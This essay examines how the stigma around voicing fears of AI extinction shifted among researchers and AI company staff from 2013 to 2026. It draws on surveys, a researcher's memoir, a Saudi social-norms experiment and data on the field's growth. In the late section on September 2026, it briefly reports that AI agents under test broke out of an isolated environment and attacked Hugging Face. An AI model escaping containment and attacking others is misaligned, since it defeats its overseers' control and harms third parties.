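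Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, most of them academics, to find out how well researchers know the arguments about AI risk. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Those people may say little at work because they think the risk is worth studying but also overstated.

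Many respondents hardly knew the field's basic vocabulary. For instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as not being switched off, 63% had never heard of the term or knew only the name. Among respondents who knew fairly well what scalable oversight is (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

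Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, who know the terms because of their work. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, in some cases a warning about AI by Stuart Russell, and their opinions barely changed. This result doesn't support the idea that one good article would change most sceptics' minds, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of what a proper course would do. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

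Unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't rule out Bensinger's explanation either, because silence could be causing it. Researchers won't hear the arguments at work if the colleagues who know them never bring them up. Bensinger thought that many people in the field had never heard the case for AI risk in any detail. Better evidence against his explanation would be a department where worried researchers talk freely, everyone has listened to their arguments, and most of the others are still not worried.

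### Pay, secrecy and a life's work

People who worry about AI sometimes cite Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to convince a man of anything that would cost him his pay. Bensinger thought pay was only a small part of why researchers stay silent. They could talk about AI risk far more than they did without coming close to having to resign, and many had other good jobs open to them. This argument is more convincing for a senior engineer than for a student whose visa depends on her place in a lab.

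Some people may also stay silent because they have not yet accepted that AI is dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, began to warn publicly in 2023 that AI could endanger humanity. By his own account, he had come across the arguments well before then but had not taken them to heart. He has written that researchers want to feel good about their work, and that this makes it hard to accept that the work could do great harm.

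This is a recollection by someone who did change his mind, and one famous professor's feelings may not be typical. But he had a secure post and an outstanding reputation, so fear for his job probably didn't hold him back. His account also makes it harder to distinguish researchers who are worried but silent from those who are unconvinced. Someone who avoids thinking an argument through because she dislikes where it leads will truthfully answer in a survey that she isn't very worried.

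Staff at AI companies may also have legal reasons for silence. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees, some of them anonymous, signed an open letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Such agreements explain public silence better than silence among colleagues, because they mainly restrict what people can tell outsiders. An engineer can usually still tell a coworker that she is frightened. But the agreements can prevent worried people at different companies from finding out about one another. A university researcher who hears nothing alarming from her friends at those companies may, like the students in the smoke, take their calm as a sign that all is well.

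## How has the stigma of talking about AI risk changed?

In September 2026, two years after thirteen employees signed a letter about confidentiality agreements, staff at leading AI companies were writing under their own names that AI might kill everyone. Speaking up had clearly become easier for them, but this change came at different times for AI researchers, for company staff, and for politicians and the public, and in some years speaking up got harder again.

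Nobody seems to have surveyed these people year after year about how comfortable they feel raising AI risk, so the evidence is indirect and much of it comes from memory. One of the fuller accounts is *Diary of a “Doomer”*, a memoir in several parts that David Krueger published in 2026 about more than twelve years of arguing with other AI researchers. Krueger is the Montreal professor who told Transformer that most academics had long seen AI safety as very fringe. The memoir is one man's recollection, and because he also runs Evitable, a non-profit set up to help society confront the risks of AI, he has some reason to remember himself as right early and his colleagues as slow.

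### Drinks in Montreal

Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots. Only a handful of research groups took it seriously then. He expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry about extinction, would look forward to machines replacing people, or would have hardly thought about the issue, and he found that the last was true of most of them.

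Krueger kept quiet at first because he didn't know how people would react. Then, over drinks, a labmate asked the table what would happen once AI surpassed people. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth". As he remembers it, everyone looked at him as if he were crazy, and they still seemed to think he was after he explained.

They may have been reacting to the phrase as much as to the worry. The subject can't have been forbidden, since a labmate had brought it up. But Krueger remembers that they seemed surprised he had views on it at all, so apparently people could wonder about superhuman AI over a beer but were thought odd if they had a serious answer.

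### Hawking, Musk and a 66-reply argument

The public first heard about AI risk from people far more famous than any AI researcher. In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in an article that people might not be able to control AI in the long run. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out a few months later. In October, Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

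Krueger recalls that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed. They could dismiss Bostrom as a philosopher. Russell had co-written the main textbook on AI and had raised the problem at a conference in 2013, which should have made him harder to dismiss, but Krueger's colleagues wrote him off as a specialist in an older kind of AI. The publicity that let newspapers discuss extinction may also have made the subject more embarrassing for researchers, who could now seem to have got their opinions from Musk.

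In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, gathered AI researchers and others in Puerto Rico. It also published an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, with a list of research priorities attached. The letter was mild enough for many researchers to sign. Krueger thought at the time that the list lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support.

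Yoshua Bengio, then one of Krueger's supervisors, sent his research group's mailing list a radio interview in which he had played down the worries, and an article criticising the letter. Krueger answered that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, with 21 from Krueger, 11 from Bengio and about half from other people. Krueger remembers Bengio blaming the fears on too much science fiction, and arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent.

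Krueger writes that virtually everyone he talked to in those years mocked him or called him crazy. Yet his first email to the list, which he reproduces, said that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". Both could be true, but the email is better evidence of how things looked in 2015 than a memoir written a decade later. The head of a laboratory also wrote 11 emails about the subject to a master's student, which makes it hard to call the subject taboo. Krueger put up with ridicule and went on to professorships at Cambridge and Montreal, but students who dropped the subject after being mocked wouldn't have written memoirs about it.

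In 2015, Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared worrying about AI risk to fearing overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem was too far off to work on, not that it could never arise, so researchers who agreed with him could change their minds without much embarrassment if AI improved faster than they expected.

### Polite strangers

In 2016 a group of researchers, several of them at Google, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper discussed problems such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody had told it not to. A machine learning researcher could work on that problem without having an opinion on whether AI might end the world. According to Krueger, a leading machine learning conference also held its first AI safety workshop around this time.

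When Krueger met strangers at conferences, he would explain that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say that was cool, and that they worked on computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried too, they said they mostly thought about their own research. Krueger felt they were treating him like a member of a cult, politely changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

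People had become polite about AI risk instead of mocking it, but we can't tell what the strangers thought. Some may have been avoiding an awkward subject, while others may have been more interested in computer vision.

The word "safety" became respectable before talk of extinction did. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from autumn 2019 of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. However, the two surveys used different definitions of AI safety. The 2016 definition was research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and its examples included work on long-term existential risks. The 2019 definition was making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what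 their operators intend. Many people could support that and still think it silly to worry about extinction. Zhang and colleagues say the new definition may explain some of the increase.

Company staff did criticise their employers on other issues. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In the 2019 survey, a quarter of researchers said they would speak out in the media or online if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. People don't always do what they say they would in surveys, but the Google petition shows that many did protest. If the same employees rarely mentioned extinction, fear of their managers can't be the whole reason. They may also have expected colleagues to understand an objection to weapons better than a worry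 about extinction.

Some company researchers argued openly against caution. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini recalls representing Google in a discussion of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. He went because he thought the fear was unreasonable. He now says he was right about GPT-2 for the wrong reason, since it was harmless because it was incompetent, and that the people who worried about later models had a point.

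### The spring of 2023

In the third part of his memoir, which covers the years of large language models, Krueger says AI researchers came to see that safety problems were real more because of the technology itself than because of any change in the culture. A chatbot that makes things up or insults its user isn't doing what its developers wanted, and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, anyone with a web browser could see this happen.

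When the editors of the magazine Asterisk began commissioning an issue on AI in January 2023, they expected their hardest job would be persuading anyone outside a small community of "professional worriers" to take the risks seriously. By the time they wrote their introduction, a couple of months of essays in the New Yorker, the Financial Times and elsewhere had changed the conversation, and they described a "vibe shift".

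In March, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models, and it later passed 30,000 signatures. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, resigned from Google. The essay *Can Humanity Survive AI* reports that he did so to speak more freely about the risk of future AI wiping out humanity. If Hinton, who could presumably have retired comfortably at any time, felt he had to leave before speaking, a junior employee would have had more reason to hesitate.

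Later that month, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*). Krueger says he initiated it. Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of the three leading AI companies signed it. *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, a newsletter from the same week, records that "no one laughed" this time when a reporter at the White House asked about extinction.

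The statement's brevity probably helped, because its signatories didn't have to agree on how AI might kill people, when, or what governments should do about it. Publishing all the names at once also meant that few of them had to go first. A doctoral student who would speak only after many others had, which Granovetter would call a high threshold, could now point to a list of famous people who had already spoken.

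Around 2013, Krueger was the only person at his table who worried about AI risk. By October 2023, critics were complaining about how much attention the subject got. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) divides the people debating AI into camps and calls "the Doomsayers" the loudest.

### Had researchers changed their minds?

When people start to say something in public, they may have come to believe it or become less afraid to say it, and listeners can't tell which from the remark alone. Suppose that at lunch in June 2023, Ruth heard her manager say for the first time that worrying about AI was reasonable. He might have thought so since 2018 but admitted it only after seeing who had signed the statement. Or ChatGPT might have convinced him that spring, and he might have felt free to voice such an opinion all along.

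Surveys can help separate the two, because a researcher filling in a form alone has less to fear than one speaking up in a meeting. AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It conducted the latest in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, compares the results.

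| Year of survey | Year by which AI has an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | Median probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

Public talk about extinction changed most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the median answer to the plainest version of the extinction question stayed at 5%. This suggests that much of the change in 2023 was in what people were willing to say. Many of the researchers who spoke out that spring probably already held similar views, like the third of respondents who were worried in Michael and colleagues' 2022 survey.

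But researchers did shorten their AI timelines by more than a decade in a single year. Someone who has always put the risk at 5% has more reason to mention it if she thinks dangerous systems could arrive during her career. She might have started talking about it for that reason alone, even if her colleagues were still just as likely to laugh at her.

The later rise in the median from 5% to 10% makes the change look larger than it was. The average answer rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and because people tend to give round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few answers change. In late 2024, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. In 2022, nearly half had already given at least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), though the question was different.

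Views changed more clearly at the pessimistic end. AI Impacts found that the share of researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Most of that rise came before ChatGPT, when, if Krueger is right, other researchers still politely avoided discussing AI risk.

Support for safety research was also high before the subject became fashionable. In late 2024, 72% of researchers wanted more of it, and Zhang and colleagues had found 68% five years earlier. The same share of researchers, 34%, wanted AI to develop faster as wanted it to develop more slowly. The share who wanted a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%.

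### Dietterich declines

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of them were written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, an assumption that not all researchers accept. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully.

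His point about assumptions applies well to the question behind the rise from 3% to 9%, where respondents had to assume that such machines will exist. It applies less to the extinction question in the table, where they simply estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause extinction or a similar disaster.

The answers depend on the wording of the question, though, sometimes illogically. In 2022, the median estimate was 10% for extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, but 5% for extinction caused by AI in any way, which includes the first case. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but neither number is a precise measure of what researchers believe.

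Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions left out how AI was supposed to cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, noted that the organisers hadn't included the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations. Grace replied that there should be at least one survey on whether AI researchers think existential risk is a concern.

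A slanted question could make every figure too high, but it wouldn't explain a rise between two surveys that used the same wording. A bigger problem would be if worried researchers had become more willing to take part over the years. AI Impacts tried to prevent this in 2022 by leaving AI risk out of the invitation and paying most people who completed the survey. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023, but they couldn't check how worried the nonrespondents were. In 2024 only about one in ten of those invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less, so the surveys are weak evidence about company staff. They also don't cover anything after December 2024.

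### FTX, the OpenAI board and "doomer"

As extinction became easier to discuss, people found it harder to admit a connection with effective altruism. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's best-known donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. A year later, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Two of the four directors who had removed him had links to effective altruism. Many commentators interpreted the dismissal as a failed coup by people afraid of AI, although the board had said only that Altman hadn't been consistently candid with it.

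Neither event changed how dangerous AI was, but AI safety shared donors, friends and office space with effective altruism, so critics could now use one to discredit the other. Some of Dietterich's colleagues suggested that the movement's money had influenced the AI Impacts surveys. Grace told Scientific American that she supposed she could denounce effective altruism, and pointed out that she had written a well-known piece setting out arguments against expecting extinction. In the same article, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a journalist and communications researcher, said that the movement's reputation was deteriorating and that a backlash was coming.

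Alexander Berger, who runs the funder Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that about ten years ago people found his organisation's interest in AI safety "really weird". He thinks its early AI safety grants now look prescient. He said the effective altruist label carries "a lot of baggage" and has taken many blows to its reputation, though he still believes in the goal. If his experience is typical, some of the stigma has moved from AI safety to the movement that promoted it. Researchers who worry about AI risk can deal with this by not calling themselves effective altruists.

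AI safety advocates have found it harder to get rid of the label "doomer". Krueger says nobody used the word when he was arguing with Bengio on the mailing list. *Can Humanity Survive AI* gives it as another name for AI safety advocates, a group that includes both an engineer who puts the chance of disaster at 5% and wants better tests and a campaigner who expects extinction and wants all development to stop. A LessWrong reader complained that a critical essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, had no single doomer movement to criticise. The word also suggests gloom, so someone called a doomer may spend her time denying that she is gloomy instead of explaining why she thinks a 5% risk is too high.

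People don't always mean the label as an insult. Krueger put it in the title of his memoir, in quotation marks, and by 2026 reporters were using it as an ordinary name for people who worry about extinction. Counting how often it appears in print would therefore be a poor measure of stigma.

### 2025, when politicians lost interest

In February 2025, US vice-president JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The same week, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Britain had hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

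The public also talked less about AI risk. In March 2026 a Canadian research centre introduced an interview with the question *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* The centre answered that people had started using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties, and had moved on.

They may still have believed in the danger. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, notes that in the same poll 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The 53% may not reflect deep conviction, since people can answer "somewhat likely" without having thought much about it. Still, it would be wrong to infer from politicians' silence in 2025 that voters thought the idea absurd.

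Researchers didn't follow the politicians either. That October, Carlini, who had argued in 2019 that OpenAI was being too careful, gave a keynote at the Conference on Language Models, which he later published as *Are large language models worth it?* (2025). He asked an audience of people who build such models whether they should be building them, given the harm the models already do and might do later.

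### September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the attack made the risk feel real to its writer, who had found the arguments about extinction convincing since 2022. The writer had belonged to a community where everyone could discuss AI risk freely, so stigma can't have kept the risk from feeling real earlier.

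Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear. He was describing what Kuran calls preference falsification. But this is the account of one person who had just quit in protest, and outsiders can't check private conversations.

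Some who stayed in their jobs soon backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he wrote this, whereas Hinton had left Google before he spoke. Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term (*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers, 2026).

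Palisade Research, a non-profit, then released filmed interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A Czech technology site summarised them in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, whose careers call is described earlier, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he thought absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to take part, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that some staff can now talk this way on camera, but they don't measure how many of their colleagues share these views.

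An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" gives a better idea of numbers. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it. That is about three times Glass.ai's count of safety staff at four leading companies, so even if the count was low, many of the signatories probably had other jobs. An engineer who improves models takes a different sort of risk by signing than someone who works on safety. Most staff at those companies didn't sign. Some may have disagreed, and others may have had no time to read it or been afraid to sign.

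Company leaders had made it easier for their employees to talk about AI risk. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development, and Altman and Musk agreed, so an employee who said the same thing was now repeating the chief executive. But outsiders may discount warnings from people who profit from making AI sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Others thought the executives hadn't gone far enough. Irving said that the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate with one another, and that any of them could simply stop.

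Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that America should lead the AI race. This was a setback for people who want restraint, but it isn't evidence of stigma, because a president can refuse to slow AI development without looking down on the people who ask him to.

A poll for Politico, taken a few days after Coxon resigned, found worry among supporters of both parties. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63% of 2,064 American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among people who voted in 2024, 44% of Republican voters and 58% of Democratic voters wanted a pause in development. The parties differed more on whether to pause than on whether extinction was worth discussing.

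Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts extinction question to 241 language models. Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts, so they aren't new evidence about the danger. But someone too embarrassed to ask a colleague about AI risk can now ask a chatbot in private and get roughly the same estimate that AI researchers gave.

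In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In an AI Impacts survey in December 2024, only a third had preferred a slower pace. Some researchers may well have changed their minds after the events of summer 2026, but the two results can't show how many, because the surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts had asked which global pace would make people most optimistic about the next five years.

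Krueger's own standing has changed more than most. To explain how AI could get out of control, the Los Angeles Times quoted him on the danger of handing life-or-death decisions to machines, though one paragraph earlier the reporter had described this as something "AI doomers" worry about. Krueger writes that the subject finally seems to be going mainstream, but he remembers thinking the same around 2016, when strangers at conferences first stopped laughing at him.

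## Does weaker stigma bring more people into the field?

If Krueger is right that AI risk is going mainstream, people who once kept quiet about it may now be applying for AI safety jobs. The field grew quickly as the subject became easier to discuss, but nobody seems to have tested whether one caused the other. The best experiment on a similar question was done with married men in Saudi Arabia.

### From the lunch table to the application form

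Suppose Ruth's manager and several of her teammates say at lunch that they worry about AI too. She learns that her colleagues share her concern, or at least respect it. She then expects that taking an evening course would do less harm to her reputation, and is more willing to sign up. Any of these steps can fail. She may already have guessed her colleagues' views correctly, or she may still fear the director who decides on promotions. She may also stop worrying about her reputation but find that she can't afford to change careers.

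Only the first link has direct evidence from AI researchers, and that evidence isn't encouraging. Respondents to Michael and colleagues' 2022 survey already knew roughly how many of their colleagues thought AGI should be a priority, so they would have learned little from the true figure. Nobody seems to have measured how much damage researchers expect from raising the subject, or whether those who expect less are more likely to apply for safety work.

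80,000 Hours thinks it is rare for someone to give up on AI safety after one bad impression, because even a mediocre introduction often makes people curious. If so, jokes from peers about robots may deter few people from joining the field. But 80,000 Hours admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

### Five hundred husbands in Riyadh

In early 2018, only 4% of young married Saudi men in a national survey had a wife who worked outside the home. Husbands there commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott tested in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020) whether some husbands withheld permission because they misjudged what other men thought about women working.

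Researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. The average man knew about half of the others in his group. Each man stated anonymously whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and guessed how many of the others would agree. The average guess was 63%, but 87% agreed.

Half of the men, chosen at random, then saw the true figures for their group. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that sends women job openings. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men and asked what their wives had done since.

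| Outcome | Men who saw no figures | Men who saw the true figures |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had an interview for such a job | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife had such a job | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The last three rows rely on the husbands' own reports. About a quarter of the men dropped out of the follow-up, though at similar rates in both groups.

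The extra sign-ups came from men who had underestimated the others' support or guessed it exactly. Their sign-up rate rose from 21% to 34%. Among men who had guessed too high, the rate went from 31% to 28%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The new belief lasted until the follow-up, when men who had seen the figures guessed that 57% of their neighbours would support women working, while the other men guessed 44%.

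Bursztyn and colleagues interpret this as a fall in expected disapproval, but they didn't measure that directly. They also didn't ask the men for their own opinions again, so the figures may have changed a few men's minds about whether women should work. The men could also have concluded that more firms were willing to hire women, but that seems unlikely to explain much, because the figures barely changed their estimates of how many firms had workplaces suitable for women.

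A second experiment is closer to the situation of an AI safety applicant, because the participants were choosing work for themselves. They were 291 women who had said they were interested in a day of interviewing by phone from home. A Saudi survey company offered them 20% more pay to do the interviews in shopping malls instead. It told a random half of them that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. Of the women who were told this, 33% chose the malls, compared with 18% of the others. On the day, 27% of the first group and 15% of the second turned up.

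*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women's employment. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family. People can misjudge one norm but not a closely related one, so it matters exactly what researchers ask about AI.

### Why an AI lab may be different

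The Saudi men misjudged their neighbours' views by 24 percentage points on average, and the truth was reassuring. An AI researcher who learned her colleagues' true views might find that most want more safety research but consider a catastrophe unlikely. That could reassure her that they would respect a move into safety work, but it could discourage her if she had assumed they were all secretly as frightened as she was.

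Any misperception among AI researchers may have shrunk since 2023. In another survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, actual support for women's employment was 84%. Men who discussed the subject very often with friends and relatives guessed 80% on average, while those who discussed it very rarely guessed 44%. If talking corrects people's guesses, years of public argument about extinction have probably corrected many researchers' guesses. But Bursztyn and colleagues note that the causation could be reversed, with men staying quiet because they guess that others would disapprove.

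The sacrifices were also much smaller in Saudi Arabia. The men gave up a $5 gift card and the women committed to a day's work, whereas Ruth gave up a steady job. People who will make a small sacrifice once they expect less disapproval may still refuse to make a large one.

Even if weaker stigma leads to more applications, the field might not grow. The Saudi wives applied for jobs nearly three times as often, with no clear rise in employment. In an analysis of its own selection process, MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 fellowship and about 120 offers. If weaker stigma had doubled the number of applicants, MATS might have chosen different people, but it would have had the same number of places. The field would have grown only if somebody had paid for more.

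### New organisations by year

The count of 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025 comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). McAleese had estimated that 300 people worked in technical research and 100 in non-technical work in 2022, so technical research doubled in three years while non-technical work grew fivefold.

McAleese's lists also give the year in which each organisation started. Leaving out one organisation that appears twice on the technical list, the numbers starting each year are:

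| Year | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 or earlier | 5 | 6 |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 5 | 2 |
| 2017 | 1 | 2 |
| 2018 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 2 |

The small cluster in 2016 could be a delayed response to the Puerto Rico conference and open letter of January 2015, but seven organisations are too few to tell. The rise in technical organisations doesn't fit the history of stigma well. Twenty-three of them started in 2021 and 2022, more than in all earlier years combined. Almost all of these started before ChatGPT came out, when, by Krueger's account, most researchers were still politely changing the subject. Fewer started in 2023, the year of the extinction statement, than in 2022.

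Non-technical organisations fit the stigma explanation better, since their numbers rose most in 2023 and 2024. But three of the new ones are government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union, which together have 85 of the 489 non-technical workers on the list. Governments may have created them partly because the statement made concern about extinction respectable. In that case, weaker stigma helped the field grow by creating jobs rather than by making applicants less afraid of their colleagues' disapproval.

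These dates are rough. Google DeepMind is listed under 2010, when the company started, regardless of when its safety team began. A search in 2025 would also miss many groups that had already closed, which makes recent growth look faster than it was.

The staff numbers are even less useful for dating the growth. The list gives one figure per organisation, and McAleese's yearly curve seems to use that figure for every year since the organisation started. The listed figures for organisations that existed by 2017 add up to about 220 workers, but 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at a few dozen people that year.

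McAleese's earlier forecast offers a rough check on whether growth sped up. In 2022 he fitted a curve that predicted 484 technical workers for 2025, and he later counted 620, or 28% more. The extra 136 people could be due to weaker stigma, other changes after 2022, or a more thorough search the second time.

### Applications to MATS

Applications should respond to stigma sooner than staff numbers do, because an applicant doesn't need to wait for a vacancy. MATS's first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows, according to the programme's page *Summer 2022*. A comment under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by Ryan Kidd of MATS, gives the acceptance rate as 33%, which implies about 95 applicants. A year later there were 461 applicants, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written site whose figure needs checking.

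If that figure is right, applications rose almost fivefold in the year that ChatGPT came out. MATS also advertised more widely for the 2023 cohort, according to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*. MATS posted on Twitter, got a mention on a popular YouTube channel about AI safety, and approached student groups, which had been growing. When it described these changes, MATS had not yet seen a massive influx from the advertising, so the adverts may explain little of the rise.

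Applications grew from 461 in 2023 to 2,200 in 2026, a factor of about 1.7 a year. Kidd puts the factor at 1.8, but says the number of working researchers grows by a factor of only 1.25 a year. Over four years, Kidd's rates would multiply applications by more than ten and researchers by about two and a half. Evidently, more willing people are not enough to make the field grow as fast as interest in it.

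The 2026 figures can't show whether that summer's warnings from company staff attracted anyone. MATS had counted its summer applicants by May, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) gives 7 June as the deadline for the next cohort, but the attack on Hugging Face came in July and Coxon resigned in September. The figure for BlueDot Impact's courses can't show a change in 2026 either, because 80,000 Hours gives only a total of more than 7,000 people reached since 2021.

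### Too many causes at once

Stigma weakened just as AI became much more capable, and better AI could have produced the field's growth by itself. ChatGPT may have frightened people who had never cared what their colleagues thought. Language models also gave researchers much more to do in interpretability and the safety of such models, two of the three largest categories of technical work in McAleese's count.

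Funders also affect how fast the field grows. Kidd says that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, and that an influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement because it would dilute the field's quality. If funders became more willing to support fast growth, hiring could jump without any change in stigma.

Applying has also become more attractive. The autumn 2026 fellowship pays $5,000 a month and covers housing, meals and travel, and MATS now plans three cohorts a year. Someone who already respected the field but needed a salary can now afford to try it. Language models also make applications quicker to write, and MATS found that reviewers seemed to mark down applicants whose text looked machine-written.

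Kidd says that the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold each year after the 2022 memo, and 80,000 Hours agrees that the industry is growing faster than the safety field in both money and staff. The safety field has thus fallen further behind as ridicule faded, though one might have expected it to catch up if ridicule had been the main thing holding it back. The companies' far greater wealth may be the reason, so stigma may still have had an effect, but this suggests the effect was small next to other forces.

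80,000 Hours accepts that language models brought a surge of interest in everything to do with AI, but doubts that AI safety would have grown nearly as much without people recruiting and training others. Its main evidence is the Coefficient Giving survey in which most respondents named a field-building project among their main influences. It also argues that recruiting is easier now because many people are already worried about AI.

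Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows how much each cause contributed. The survey leaves out people who encountered the same programmes and did something else. The second argument implies that the causes multiply each other's effects. If a course persuades one student in 100 when the subject is embarrassing and three in 100 when it isn't, the two extra students depend on both the course and the change in attitudes. 80,000 Hours is also a field-building organisation, so it has an interest in the answer.

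### Newcomers who worry less

People who joined AI safety when it was embarrassing had to care about it a lot. As the field becomes respectable, it may attract people who want an interesting, well-paid job but care little about the risk of extinction.

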